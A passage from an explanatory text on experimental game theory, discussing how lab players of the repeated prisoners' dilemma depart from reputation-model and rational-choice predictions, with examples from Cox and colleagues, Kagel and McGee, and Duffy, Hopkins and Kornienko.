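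These results are stronger evidence against the tit-for-tat model than against reputation models in general. A second mover who always cooperated until round 8 might seem to be a type committed to cooperating until then. Cox and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which players estimate how long an opponent will cooperate without considering whether doing so would be rational for the opponent.

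For example, a second mover who has just seen cooperation can defect now and get 12, followed by 4 in the next round. If she cooperates, she gets 7 now and can defect in the next round, which gives her 12 if the first mover cooperates again and 4 if he does not. Cooperating now is better if she thinks he will cooperate again with probability above 5/8. She can make this choice from experience alone, without considering what he believes about her type.

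In the final phase of the sequential equilibrium, an undecided first mover cooperates with probability 5/8 to keep the second mover willing to randomise. Someone who follows the simpler rule could therefore make the same choices as someone who works out the whole equilibrium. An experimenter can vary a known ε to find out whether people respond to it, but the players' moves alone may not show whether they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

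Conversations between players give more direct evidence about their reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two played the repeated prisoners' dilemma and discussed each decision by computer chat. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same. Kagel and McGee found no sign that teams tried to imitate an irrational player or to work out what their opponents believed about them.

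People also depart from rational choice theory's predictions when they know their opponent's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoners' dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then always defect. Only 1–3% of participants always chose as the theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Mistaken beliefs about the opponent's type cannot explain these departures.
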